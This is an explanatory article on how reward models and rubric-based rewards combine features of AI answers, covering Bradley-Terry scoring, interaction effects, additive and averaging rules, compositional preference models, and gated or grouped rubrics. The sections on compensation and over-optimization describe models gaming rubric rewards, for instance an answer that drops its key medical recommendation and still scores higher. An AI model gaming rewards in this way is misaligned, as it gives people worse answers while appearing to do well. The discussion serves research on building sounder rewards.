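# How Reward Models Score Combinations of Liked and Disliked Features

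## Reward models, features and interactions

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a prediction of how much people would like that answer. Developers of AI assistants train it on human choices between answers, then use its scores where human judgment would be too slow or too expensive. An answer has many features, such as its length, its tone and whether its facts are right. People may like one feature and dislike another, and their opinion of the two together need not follow from their opinions of each. For example, a confident tone can make a correct answer better but a wrong answer worse. The reward model must score the confident wrong answer too, and the way it is built doesn't guarantee that people would agree with the score.

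### How developers build and use a reward model

Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The language model's final layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a small one that outputs a single number. According to the RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the training of language models on people's judgments), the new layer usually reads the internal state at the last token, after the network has processed the whole answer. The new layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Those numbers can depend on several human-readable features at once, so tone and correctness don't have to affect the score separately.

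Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, was trained on all of a prompt's pairs together. The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, and trained it on human preference pairs. A single pass over the data gave the best results.

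The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows for two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, where r is the reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The probability of choosing y₁ therefore depends only on d, which equals the log-odds of that choice. The probability is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, and 95% when d is 3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

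The probabilities allow for disagreement between labelers, which is common. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert raises the more basic worry that helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all end up in one number, along with the effects of the labeler's culture and the screen layout. He thinks human preferences meet essentially none of the conditions under which utility theory would justify such a number.

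*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several stages at which developers use the scores. They use them to filter training data and to pick the best of several generated answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score well, after subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some developers skip the special training and prompt a language model to score or compare answers, which is known as using an LLM judge.

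### Main effects and interactions in one example

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Suppose instead that people notice the error and value four kinds of answer as follows, using invented numbers on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hesitant** | 2 | −1 |
| **Confident** | 3 | −2 |

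Confidence adds 1 to the score of a right answer and subtracts 1 from the score of a wrong one. So people prefer the confident version 73% of the time when both answers are right, and 27% when both are wrong.

A feature's main effect is the change in score from adding it, averaged over the levels of the other features. For confidence, it is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. For wrongness, it is the average of −3 (in hesitant answers) and −5 (in confident ones), which is −4.

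The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one feature changes when the other is present. Write s for the value of an answer, with a first digit for confident (1) or hesitant (0) and a second for wrong (1) or right (0). Then the interaction is

s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀ = −2 − 3 − (−1) + 2 = −2.

Subtracting the effects of confidence (−1 minus +1) or the effects of wrongness (−5 minus −3) gives the same −2, so the interaction belongs to the pair of features rather than to either one. A score with no interactions is additive, meaning it is the sum of one value per feature. An additive score that matched the other three cells would give the confident wrong answer 0, which is two points too high.

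Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) complain that researchers often read an interaction directly from the raw averages, when by definition it is only what remains after removing the other effects. Here the overall mean is 0.5, and the main effects predict 2.5 for right answers and −1.5 for wrong ones, whatever their tone. Subtracting these predictions from the averages leaves the interaction, which is +0.5 for confident right and hesitant wrong answers and −0.5 for the other two. Whether people like confident wrong answers depends on the main effects as well as the interaction.

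A main effect of 0 can be misleading on its own. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) regressed an open-source reward model's scores on 19 yes-or-no features of the texts in a large preference dataset. With other features held equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher. The regression has no interaction terms, so it can't show whether eloquence raises the score of harmful text, or lowers it and raises the score of other text enough to make up the difference. The same method would give confidence a coefficient of 0 if it were applied to the four values above with equal numbers of each kind of answer. If four in five answers were right, whatever their tone, the coefficient would be +0.6, even though the four values were the same.

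### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Some interactions appear or vanish depending on the scale used to measure the outcome. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychologists who measure the probability of a response to learn about something that underlies it, such as memory. Their conclusions depend on how the underlying variable maps onto response probability.

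Rohrer and Arslan (2021) use simulated data on a company that offers mentoring to stop employees quitting. Mentoring cuts the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The reduction is much larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger among remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59), so the sign of the interaction depends on the scale used.

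The interaction in the confidence example can't do that. It is a crossover interaction: confidence raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another. Take any rescaling f that preserves order, so that whatever scored higher before still scores higher. Then f(3) − f(2) is positive, because 3 is more than 2, and f(−2) − f(−1) is negative. The new interaction is

[f(−2) − f(−1)] − [f(3) − f(2)],

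a negative number minus a positive one, which is negative for every such f. Rescaling can alter its size but can't remove it.

If the confident wrong answer is worth −0.5 instead of −2, confidence helps in both settings, by 1 in right answers and by 0.5 in wrong ones, and the interaction is −0.5. Relabeling the four values −1, −0.5, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order, but confidence now adds 1 everywhere and the interaction disappears. Relabeling them as 0, 2, 3 and 4 brings it back as +1. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn that interactions of this kind don't support unambiguous conclusions about the psychological process behind them. They are ambiguous because, as *Buy three but get only two* explains, two main effects alone would produce the same data when measured on a nonlinear scale. Bounded rating scales often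 cause this problem, because an answer already close to 5 out of 5 has little room to gain from a better tone.

An analyst has to check for a crossover in both directions. Wrongness lowers the value of both hesitant and confident answers, so an analyst who looked only at its effect would miss the crossover in the original table. Main effects can also change with the scale. Stretching the top of the scale so that the 3 becomes a 4 raises the main effect of confidence from 0 to +0.5.

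Reward model scores have a scale because the Bradley-Terry formula translates a score gap of 1 into a 73% choice rate, but this depends on an assumption about how noisy people's choices are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the noise must also be estimated, multiplying rewards and noise by the same positive number changes none of the predicted choices. An interaction of −2 could then equally be −1 or −4.

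Whether a removable interaction matters also depends on how the scores are used. It is harmless when a developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, because that requires only the right order, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores. In an example from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), the raw reward multiplies the probability of a marginally better answer, relative to a very good one, by 10. After a rescaling that flattens the top of the scale, the factor is 1.01. So a developer who trains on the scores can't dismiss an interaction just because some other scale would remove it.

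### What choices identify

Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those answers, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal assistant under the usual training objective. Developers set the constant by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the answers its labelers had written scored 0 on average.

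This becomes a problem with features of the prompt. Suppose the assistant always answers easy questions correctly and hard questions incorrectly. Wrongness is then in effect a feature of the prompt, and labelers never compare a right answer with a wrong one. They still prefer confidence 73% of the time on easy questions and 27% of the time on hard ones, so the log-odds are still +1 and −1 and the interaction is still −2. But changing the values for the wrong answers from −1 and −2 to 9 and 8 would leave the labelers' choices the same while changing the main effect of wrongness from −4 to +6.

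Suppose a prompt feature adds *a* to the score, an answer feature adds *b*, and having both adds a further *k*. On a prompt with the feature, an answer scores *a* + *b* + *k* if it has the answer feature and *a* if it doesn't, so *a* cancels and the difference is *b* + *k*. On a prompt without the feature, the difference is *b*. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves *k*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, states the general rule that comparisons identify only the parts of a linear reward that affect differences.

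Even k can't be estimated unless the data contain the right pairs. If no labeler ever compares a hesitant answer to a hard question with a confident one, the choices contain no information about that difference, and how the network scores it depends on its other training. Pairs that differ in several ways provide limited information about each difference. When someone prefers a confident right answer to a hesitant wrong one, the label doesn't record whether confidence or correctness decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this weakness causal ambiguity.

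The arbitrary constant doesn't affect comparisons within a prompt, but it can distort comparisons across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without this information ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when used to select the best 30% of answers from all prompts together, they chose answers with ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The safe way to measure interactions between a prompt feature and an answer feature is to take score differences within each prompt and compare those differences across prompts.

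### Three views and four questions

On the additive view, the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, and interactions are small enough to ignore. A rival view is that interactions are real but follow a fixed rule, such as one where a serious fault cancels any merit. Others argue that a combination can have properties its parts lack, as the idea of a pet fish does, so no rule applied to the values of the parts will reliably give the value of the whole.

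How far do people's judgments of combinations differ from the sum of their judgments of the individual features? What does a trained network predict for a combination that was not in its preference data? Do the scores of reward models and LLM judges match people's judgments of combinations? When they don't, how can developers find the errors?

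## The view that the value of a combination is the sum of its parts

The main advantage of the additive view is that it requires few numbers. Thirteen yes-or-no features can occur in 8,192 combinations, and estimating a separate value for each would take a huge number of judgments, many of them about answers that hardly ever occur. An additive rule needs 13 numbers and a constant. Letting every pair of features interact would add another 78. Once a developer has estimated the 13 numbers from ordinary answers, the rule gives a value for every combination, including novel ones. People can also read the numbers and object if length counts for more than accuracy. Weighted-sum rubrics use the same rule, usually with weights set by hand.

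Additive rules also fit many datasets well, including some on how AI agents choose products to buy. But a good fit is weaker evidence of additivity than it seems, because an additive rule can fit well even when features interact. In the earlier example of confident and hesitant answers, the main effects alone account for 94% of the variance among the four values and rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they miss the crossover interaction entirely. A test of additivity has to look for interactions directly, as psychologists were doing decades before reward models existed.

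### Anderson's test of an additive rule

In 1962 the psychologist Norman Anderson asked 12 people to rate how likable they found imaginary persons, each described by three adjectives. He used a factorial design, which includes every combination of the adjectives chosen for each position. The first adjective could be "level-headed", "unsophisticated" or "ungrateful", for example, and the second "good-natured", "bold" or "humorless". If likableness is a sum, then replacing "ungrateful" with "level-headed" should raise the rating by the same amount for a good-natured person as for a humorless one. On a graph with one line for each first adjective, the lines should be parallel. Birnbaum (1974) credits Anderson with seeing that factorial sets of adjectives make this test possible.

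The lines were close to parallel. Anderson also analyzed each subject separately, and three of the 12 deviated significantly from the additive model. If the model were correct for all 12 and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, three or more significant results would occur only about 2% of the time. So the model fit most subjects well but was probably wrong for a few, and the other nine may have had interactions too small for the test to detect.

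Many people found the result hard to believe because adjectives seem to change one another's meaning. Boldness in a good-natured person, for example, sounds different from boldness in an ungrateful one. To give this effect a better chance to appear, a further experiment had one group write a paragraph about each person in their own words before rating them. Their ratings still formed parallel lines and differed little from those of people who had written nothing.

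In *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory*, Anderson derives the parallel lines from two assumptions, that the impression is a sum and that the rating is a linear function of the impression. Inferring these assumptions from parallel lines is less secure, because a non-additive impression and a distorted rating scale could cancel out. If the impression were the product of two positive values and people reported its logarithm, the lines would also be parallel. Anderson thinks such cancellation is no longer a serious possibility, after finding simple algebraic rules in almost every area of psychology. For example, how heavy an object feels is a sum of contributions from its weight and size.

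He argues that the value of a stimulus depends heavily on context and on the person's goals, but that stimuli seldom change one another's values while people are combining them. He also concedes that his simple rules can't handle many situations, perhaps most. His evidence comes from ratings, and he considers choices a poor basis for psychological measurement. Developers, however, train reward models mainly on choices.

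### Adding or averaging

People would also produce parallel lines if they averaged the values of the adjectives. In 1965 Anderson ran an experiment to separate the two rules, using descriptions of two or four adjectives. Some people saw two highly favorable adjectives, and others saw two highly favorable and two mildly favorable ones. If people add the values, the extra adjectives should raise the rating, since they are favorable too, but if people average, the extra adjectives should lower it by pulling down the mean. Ratings were slightly lower with the extra adjectives. Similarly, adding two mildly bad traits made a very bad person seem a little better.

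A plain average couldn't explain everything, however. Four highly favorable adjectives produced a higher rating than two, although the mean was the same. Anderson's solution was to include an initial impression, the opinion people have before they receive any information:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

R is the overall impression, sᵢ is the value of trait i and wᵢ is its weight, while s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the initial impression. Suppose every weight is 1 and the initial impression has a value of 0. Two traits worth 6 each then give (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. Adding two traits worth 2 each lowers the result to (0 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 2)/5 = 3.2, even though the sum of the trait values rises from 12 to 16. Four traits worth 6 each give 24/5 = 4.8, because the initial impression now has a fifth of the total weight instead of a third.

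If the weights are constant and the number of traits is fixed, the average is a sum divided by a constant. Birnbaum (1972) therefore classes constant-weight averaging as a special case of the additive model. For example, if two traits can each be worth 6 or 2 and the constant is 3, the impression is 4 when both are worth 6, 8/3 when only one is, and 4/3 when neither is. Raising either trait from 2 to 6 adds 4/3 whatever the other is worth, so the interaction is 0.

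The two rules make different predictions when a trait can be missing. Under averaging, a trait worth 2 raises the impression of an unknown person from 0 to 1, but lowers the impression of someone with one trait worth 6 from 3 to 8/3. This is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove. Anderson found the same pattern in judgments of US presidents. A paragraph describing middling statesmanship raised a president's rating when the other paragraph was unfavorable and lowered it when the other paragraph was favorable.

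The difference between adding and averaging also matters for AI answers. Every answer has some tone, so both rules predict that switching from a hesitant tone to a confident one has the same effect in every answer. But not every answer contains a joke. If people average, adding a mildly good joke can improve a dull answer and make an excellent one worse. A reward model that adds a fixed amount for each joke would wrongly raise the excellent answer's score.

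The evidence for averaging is broad. According to Anderson, it is by far the most common of the algebraic rules. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a technical report on how people draw inferences from samples, counts it among the two best-supported findings in research on human judgment. But people can use different rules for different tasks. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants rated economic status from sets of incomes. Sets with a higher total got higher ratings when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, but sets with a higher mean got higher ratings when the same incomes belonged to members of a group. This makes sense if families pool their money and groups don't, but it means a developer can't settle on one rule without knowing what people think they are judging.

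This view also assumes that weights are constant. Anderson notes that averaging gives parallel lines only when the levels of a factor have equal weight. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss ratings that break this pattern, in which a good trait does little to offset a bad one.

### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, turned the additive view into a method for scoring AI answers. They began by choosing 13 features that they thought people cared about. These included helpfulness, factuality, readability and level of detail, as well as faults such as bias and repetition. They then had a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 on one feature at a time, using a separate prompt for each feature. They also used the answer's length, which helped on one of their two datasets. After rescaling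 each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they fitted a logistic regression to human choices between pairs of answers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ λ_c [r_c(x, y₁) − r_c(x, y₂)]))

Here r_c is the score on feature c and λ_c is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of Σ λ_c r_c(x, y), so λ_c is the change in the log-odds that an answer is preferred when it is better by one standard deviation on feature c alone. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between an AI assistant's answers, were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality. With a weight of 0.187, people would choose the more factual of two otherwise equal answers about 55% of the time if they differed by one standard deviation.

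The weights are easy to misread. When Google's Flan-T5 was the scorer, the largest weight was +0.420, for a feature named "fail-to-consider-context". The feature's scale apparently runs opposite to its name, with higher scores for answers that do consider context. In examples scored by GPT-3.5, a sensible answer about the programming language Java got 2.117 on this feature, while the one-word answer "Robots" got −0.239.

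The tests compared the compositional models with an ordinary reward model built from the same 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5. Most tests used best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer the reward model overrates. To measure how much the scores depended on the particular training data used, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to pick answers and compared its scores with the other's. The scores of the two ordinary reward models diverged as n rose, while those of the compositional models stayed much closer together. The compositional models became consistent with only about 500 training examples.

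To test generalization, the researchers picked answers using existing reward models, trained on larger and more varied datasets, as references. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference scores than the ordinary model's did. To test over-optimization, in which raising a score further stops improving the answers, they used the reference models in place of human judges and trained new models on those models' choices. The new models' scores eventually exceeded the reference scores in every case, but the gap was smaller and appeared later for the compositional models.

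Finally, they took the answer each model scored highest out of 16 and compared it with a randomly chosen one, using Anthropic's Claude 2 as the judge. On HH-RLHF, the selected answer won 74.2% of the time when the compositional model with Flan-T5 picked it, and 58.8% when the ordinary model did. The difference was much smaller on SHP, a dataset of human-written answers to online questions, where the rates were 58.0% and 56.4%, with standard errors of about 4 points. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer instead of Flan-T5, the compositional model's rates rose to 81.0% on HH-RLHF and 67.2% on SHP, each in a single trial.

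These results are from 2023, the language models were small or are long outdated, and no people judged the selected answers. The results are good evidence that a model with 14 coefficients is harder to overfit than one with 3 billion. They are much weaker evidence that preferences are additive, because the scores from two copies of a model will agree even if the model leaves out an important interaction.

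### Features found automatically

A compositional model can only use the features someone thought to include. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, automated the choice of features. A language model compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. The procedure groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and drops any that apply to fewer than 5% of texts. It then builds the final list one feature at a time, adding the one that most helps another language model predict the original texts. Human preferences are used only after this selection, when the researchers fit a linear preference model to GPT-4's scores on the chosen features.

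The table compares the resulting models with one that used the 14 features from Go and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of human choices the model predicted correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer the model picked over another chosen at random.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
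| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

Going from 5 features to 50 improved accuracy at predicting people's choices in existing data by 4.5 points on HH-RLHF and 6 points on SHP, so a short additive model's errors come partly from the features it leaves out. The extra features didn't improve the win rate, which measures how well the model picks good answers from a new set. On SHP, the win rate fell by 13.5 points between 14 features and 50.

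### Linear rewards for new users

Additive models have another use, which is to fit a reward to one person from very little data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, trained a network on comparisons from many raters to produce a shared set of numbers for each answer, φ₁ to φ_d, which they call reward features. The reward for person h is

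r_h(x, y) = w_h₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_h_dφ_d(x, y)

For a new user, a developer freezes the network and estimates only the weights w_h, using ordinary logistic regression. The user compares some pairs of answers, and nobody has to name the features or explain their taste.

The main experiments used simulated users. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and chose the answer with the higher total. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Non-linear models did poorly, probably because 10 examples were too few for their many parameters. This illustrates the practical case for a linear rule, but the simulated users were additive by construction, so there was no non-linear pattern to learn. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as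 stand-ins for users, and these needn't be additive in any simple features. The linear method matched or beat its competitors in most cases, but none of those competitors was non-linear.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, let the weights depend on the prompt. They put several small scoring layers, called experts, on top of an existing reward model. Another small network, the router, computes a weight for each expert from the prompt, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is the weighted average of the experts' scores. In most systems of this kind, the experts end up nearly identical. Wang and colleagues added training penalties that push the router to use few experts for any one prompt but all of them across prompts. The penalties also push the experts' scores to differ.

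They then adapted the system to seven preferences, such as a taste for humor or for scientific rigor, by changing only the router. With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%. Without the penalties, the same design gained 9.57 points and reached 53.47%. Most of the improvement was on preferences that the original reward handled badly. In a separate test on individual users, the gain was only 2.47 points, though the versions without the penalties got worse.

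Using the specialized experts lowers accuracy on general preference data by about one point, from 84.82% to 83.78%. Wang and colleagues also tested two other systems meant to make rewards readable, and both were much less accurate: SARM scored 75.72% and WIMHF scored 60.43%. Both use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal state as a small number of active features. Wang and colleagues note that such systems extract their features separately from the reward training, so the features may have little to do with what people prefer.

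A router can also produce interactions. Suppose one expert adds 1 to the score for confidence and another subtracts 1. If the router uses only the first expert on easy questions and only the second on hard ones, confidence raises the score of answers to easy questions and lowers the score of answers to hard ones. The formula is still a weighted average, but the weights now vary between prompts. They are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so only the experts, not the router, could make confidence raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong answer to the same question.

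### Additive in which features?

The final layer of an ordinary reward model computes a weighted sum as well, so it may seem that every reward model is additive. It is additive in the numbers that reach the final layer, and these may already encode combinations. Let c be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one, and let e be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The four values in the earlier example are then

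s = 2 + c − 3e − 2ce

The product ce of confidence (c) and wrongness (e) is 1 only for confident wrong answers. If the earlier layers compute this product, the final layer can give it a weight of −2 and reproduce the interaction exactly. The score is then linear in c, e and ce without being additive in c and e. Barreto and colleagues state that their reward features can be arbitrarily complex non-linear functions of the text.

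The score for a named feature can also include interactions between other features. A language model that scores an answer's helpfulness takes the whole answer as input, and may give it a lower score for being confidently wrong. Helpfulness had the largest weight in the model from Go and colleagues that used GPT-3.5, so that model could fit human choices well even if tone and correctness interact strongly.

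A defender of the additive view could add "confidently wrong" to the list as a separate feature. One such addition does little harm. But if analysts may add a feature for every combination that doesn't fit, the view can never be wrong. It also loses its advantages, because thirteen features could again require thousands of numbers, and the rule would give no reliable value for a combination that nobody has judged. To be testable, the view needs a list of features fixed in advance and judgments of their combinations.

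## The view that combinations follow a fixed rule other than a sum

A single rule that covers many combinations avoids the need for a separate feature for each one. Under such a rule, there might be faults that no merit can make up for, such as failing to send a patient to hospital, however good the rest of the advice is. Some features might also count only when others are present, so that citing a source earns credit only if the source supports the claim. A correct rule of this kind would give values for new combinations as readily as a sum does.

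### Rubrics and compensation

Researchers have developed most of these rules for rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which an LLM judge checks an answer. The formula that turns the judge's verdicts into one reward is the aggregation rule. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i holds and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its weight, which is negative for faults. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

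Under this rule, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, which is called compensation. Suppose a medical rubric has one critical criterion, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, with a weight of 5, and four easy criteria with a weight of 2 each. An answer that fails only the critical criterion scores 8/13, while an answer that meets only the critical criterion and one easy criterion scores 7/13. If the critical weight were above 8, every answer that met the critical criterion would outscore every answer that failed it, but with ten easy criteria the weight would have to exceed 20.

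Compensation matters more in training than in grading, because training pushes a model toward whatever raises its reward most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to drink fluids. With equal weights, both earn the same reward, but only the decision requires clinical reasoning.

The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase. So an answer could drop its main advice, name one more relevant item and still get a higher reward.

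### A sum that works like "and"

One remedy is to transform the scores before summing them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* aims for answers that are good on every property, such as both helpful and harmless. It counts an answer as good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) and r and r_ref are the rewards of the answer and the reference. Subtracting r_ref also cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, which would otherwise affect any nonlinear transformation.

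The usual training objective maximizes a score u while penalizing drift from the original model π₀. Its ideal solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y) / γ)

where γ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers want the trained model to produce answers in proportion to π₀(y | x) P(good)^(1/γ), which shifts the original probabilities toward good answers. The two expressions match if u = log P(good), so the right score for a single property is log σ(r − r_ref).

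With several properties, u should be the log of the probability that the answer is good on all of them. If the judgments of different properties are independent for any given prompt and answer, this probability is a product, and its log is a sum:

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref)

An answer with rewards of 4 and −4 on two properties has the same raw sum, 0, as an answer with rewards of 0 on both. If the reference rewards are 0, the transformed sums are about −0.02 − 4.02 = −4.04 for the lopsided answer and −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39 for the balanced one. These correspond to a 1.8% and a 25% chance of being good on both properties. If γ is 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the lopsided one's by about 14, while training on the raw sum leaves that ratio unchanged.

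The experiments trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on the prompt. At every penalty strength tested, the transformed sum improved the model more than the raw sum did, according to a larger language model not used in the training. The models trained on the raw sum usually got worse at either helpfulness or harmlessness.

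This rule is still additive on the log scale. Whatever the other property's reward is, raising one property's reward from −4 to 0 adds 3.3 to the total, while raising it from 0 to 4 adds only 0.7. This makes it hard for a high reward on one property to make up for a low reward on the other. The two properties interact only when the scores are expressed as probabilities, where an increase in the chance of being harmless raises the score more if the answer is likely to be helpful. Returning to the log scale removes that interaction.

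The independence assumption is also restrictive. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both is 25% under independence, but without independence it could be anything from 0% to 50%. The paper acknowledges that separate rewards can't determine this combined chance in general, because it may depend on how the properties interact.

### Gates and groups

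A gate sets the reward to zero if an answer fails a mandatory criterion, so no strength elsewhere can make up for the failure. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, the reward is a weighted sum multiplied by 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and by 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate for models that answer questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more.

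Some gates cover only part of a rubric. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, an agent that violates a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score on one dimension of the rubric. The total is a weighted sum over dimensions, so good scores on other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For clinical triage, the groups are ruling out dangerous conditions, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. An answer receives a group's combined weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. The language model also rewrites each group as one description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault loses all credit for the group,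 however good the rest of it is. The reward is the sum over groups, so credit for one group can still make up for failing another.

Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains from meeting any one of them. Suppose a group has three criteria. If the model meets two of them independently, each half the time, improving on the third raises the expected reward by 25% as much as it would if the model always met the other two. If it meets each of those two 90% of the time, the figure is 81%. A model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria in groups that it usually fails.

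The table applies several rules to the rubric with one critical criterion and four easy ones. In the right-hand column, the easy criterion that the answer meets is in the same group as the critical one.

| Aggregation rule | Fails only the critical criterion | Meets the critical criterion and one easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8/13 | 7/13 |
| Gate on the critical criterion | 0 | 7/13 |
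| Two groups: critical and one easy; three easy | 6/13 | 7/13 |
| Two groups: critical and two easy; two easy | 4/13 | 0 |
| All criteria must hold | 0 | 0 |

Moving one easy criterion into the critical group makes the answer without the critical advice rank first again. Grouping prevents compensation only if the groups match what people consider inseparable.

An order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction in the log-sigmoid rule, but not the one a gate produces. Meeting another easy criterion adds 2/13 to the score of an answer that passes the gate and nothing to the score of one that fails it. To make these two effects equal, a rescaling would have to make equal scores unequal or unequal scores equal.

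### Graphs of dependence and item response models

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address features that count only when others are present. For each rubric, their method, GEAR, uses a graph with arrows from some criteria to others that depend on them. Credit for using evidence, for example, may depend on the answer being factually grounded. A penalty for leaving out a medical caveat may apply only if the answer gives clinical advice. The judge gives each criterion a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and GEAR adjusts it as follows:

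qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The product runs over the criteria j that criterion i depends on, and λⱼᵢ is the fraction of criterion i's score that remains when criterion j fails. This fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether criterion i applies at all. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 but factual grounding, a strong prerequisite, at 0.1. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If grounding scores 0.9 instead, the adjusted score rises to 0.83. The rule becomes the ordinary weighted sum when every λ is 1, and a hard gate when every λ is 0 and the verdicts are yes-or-no.

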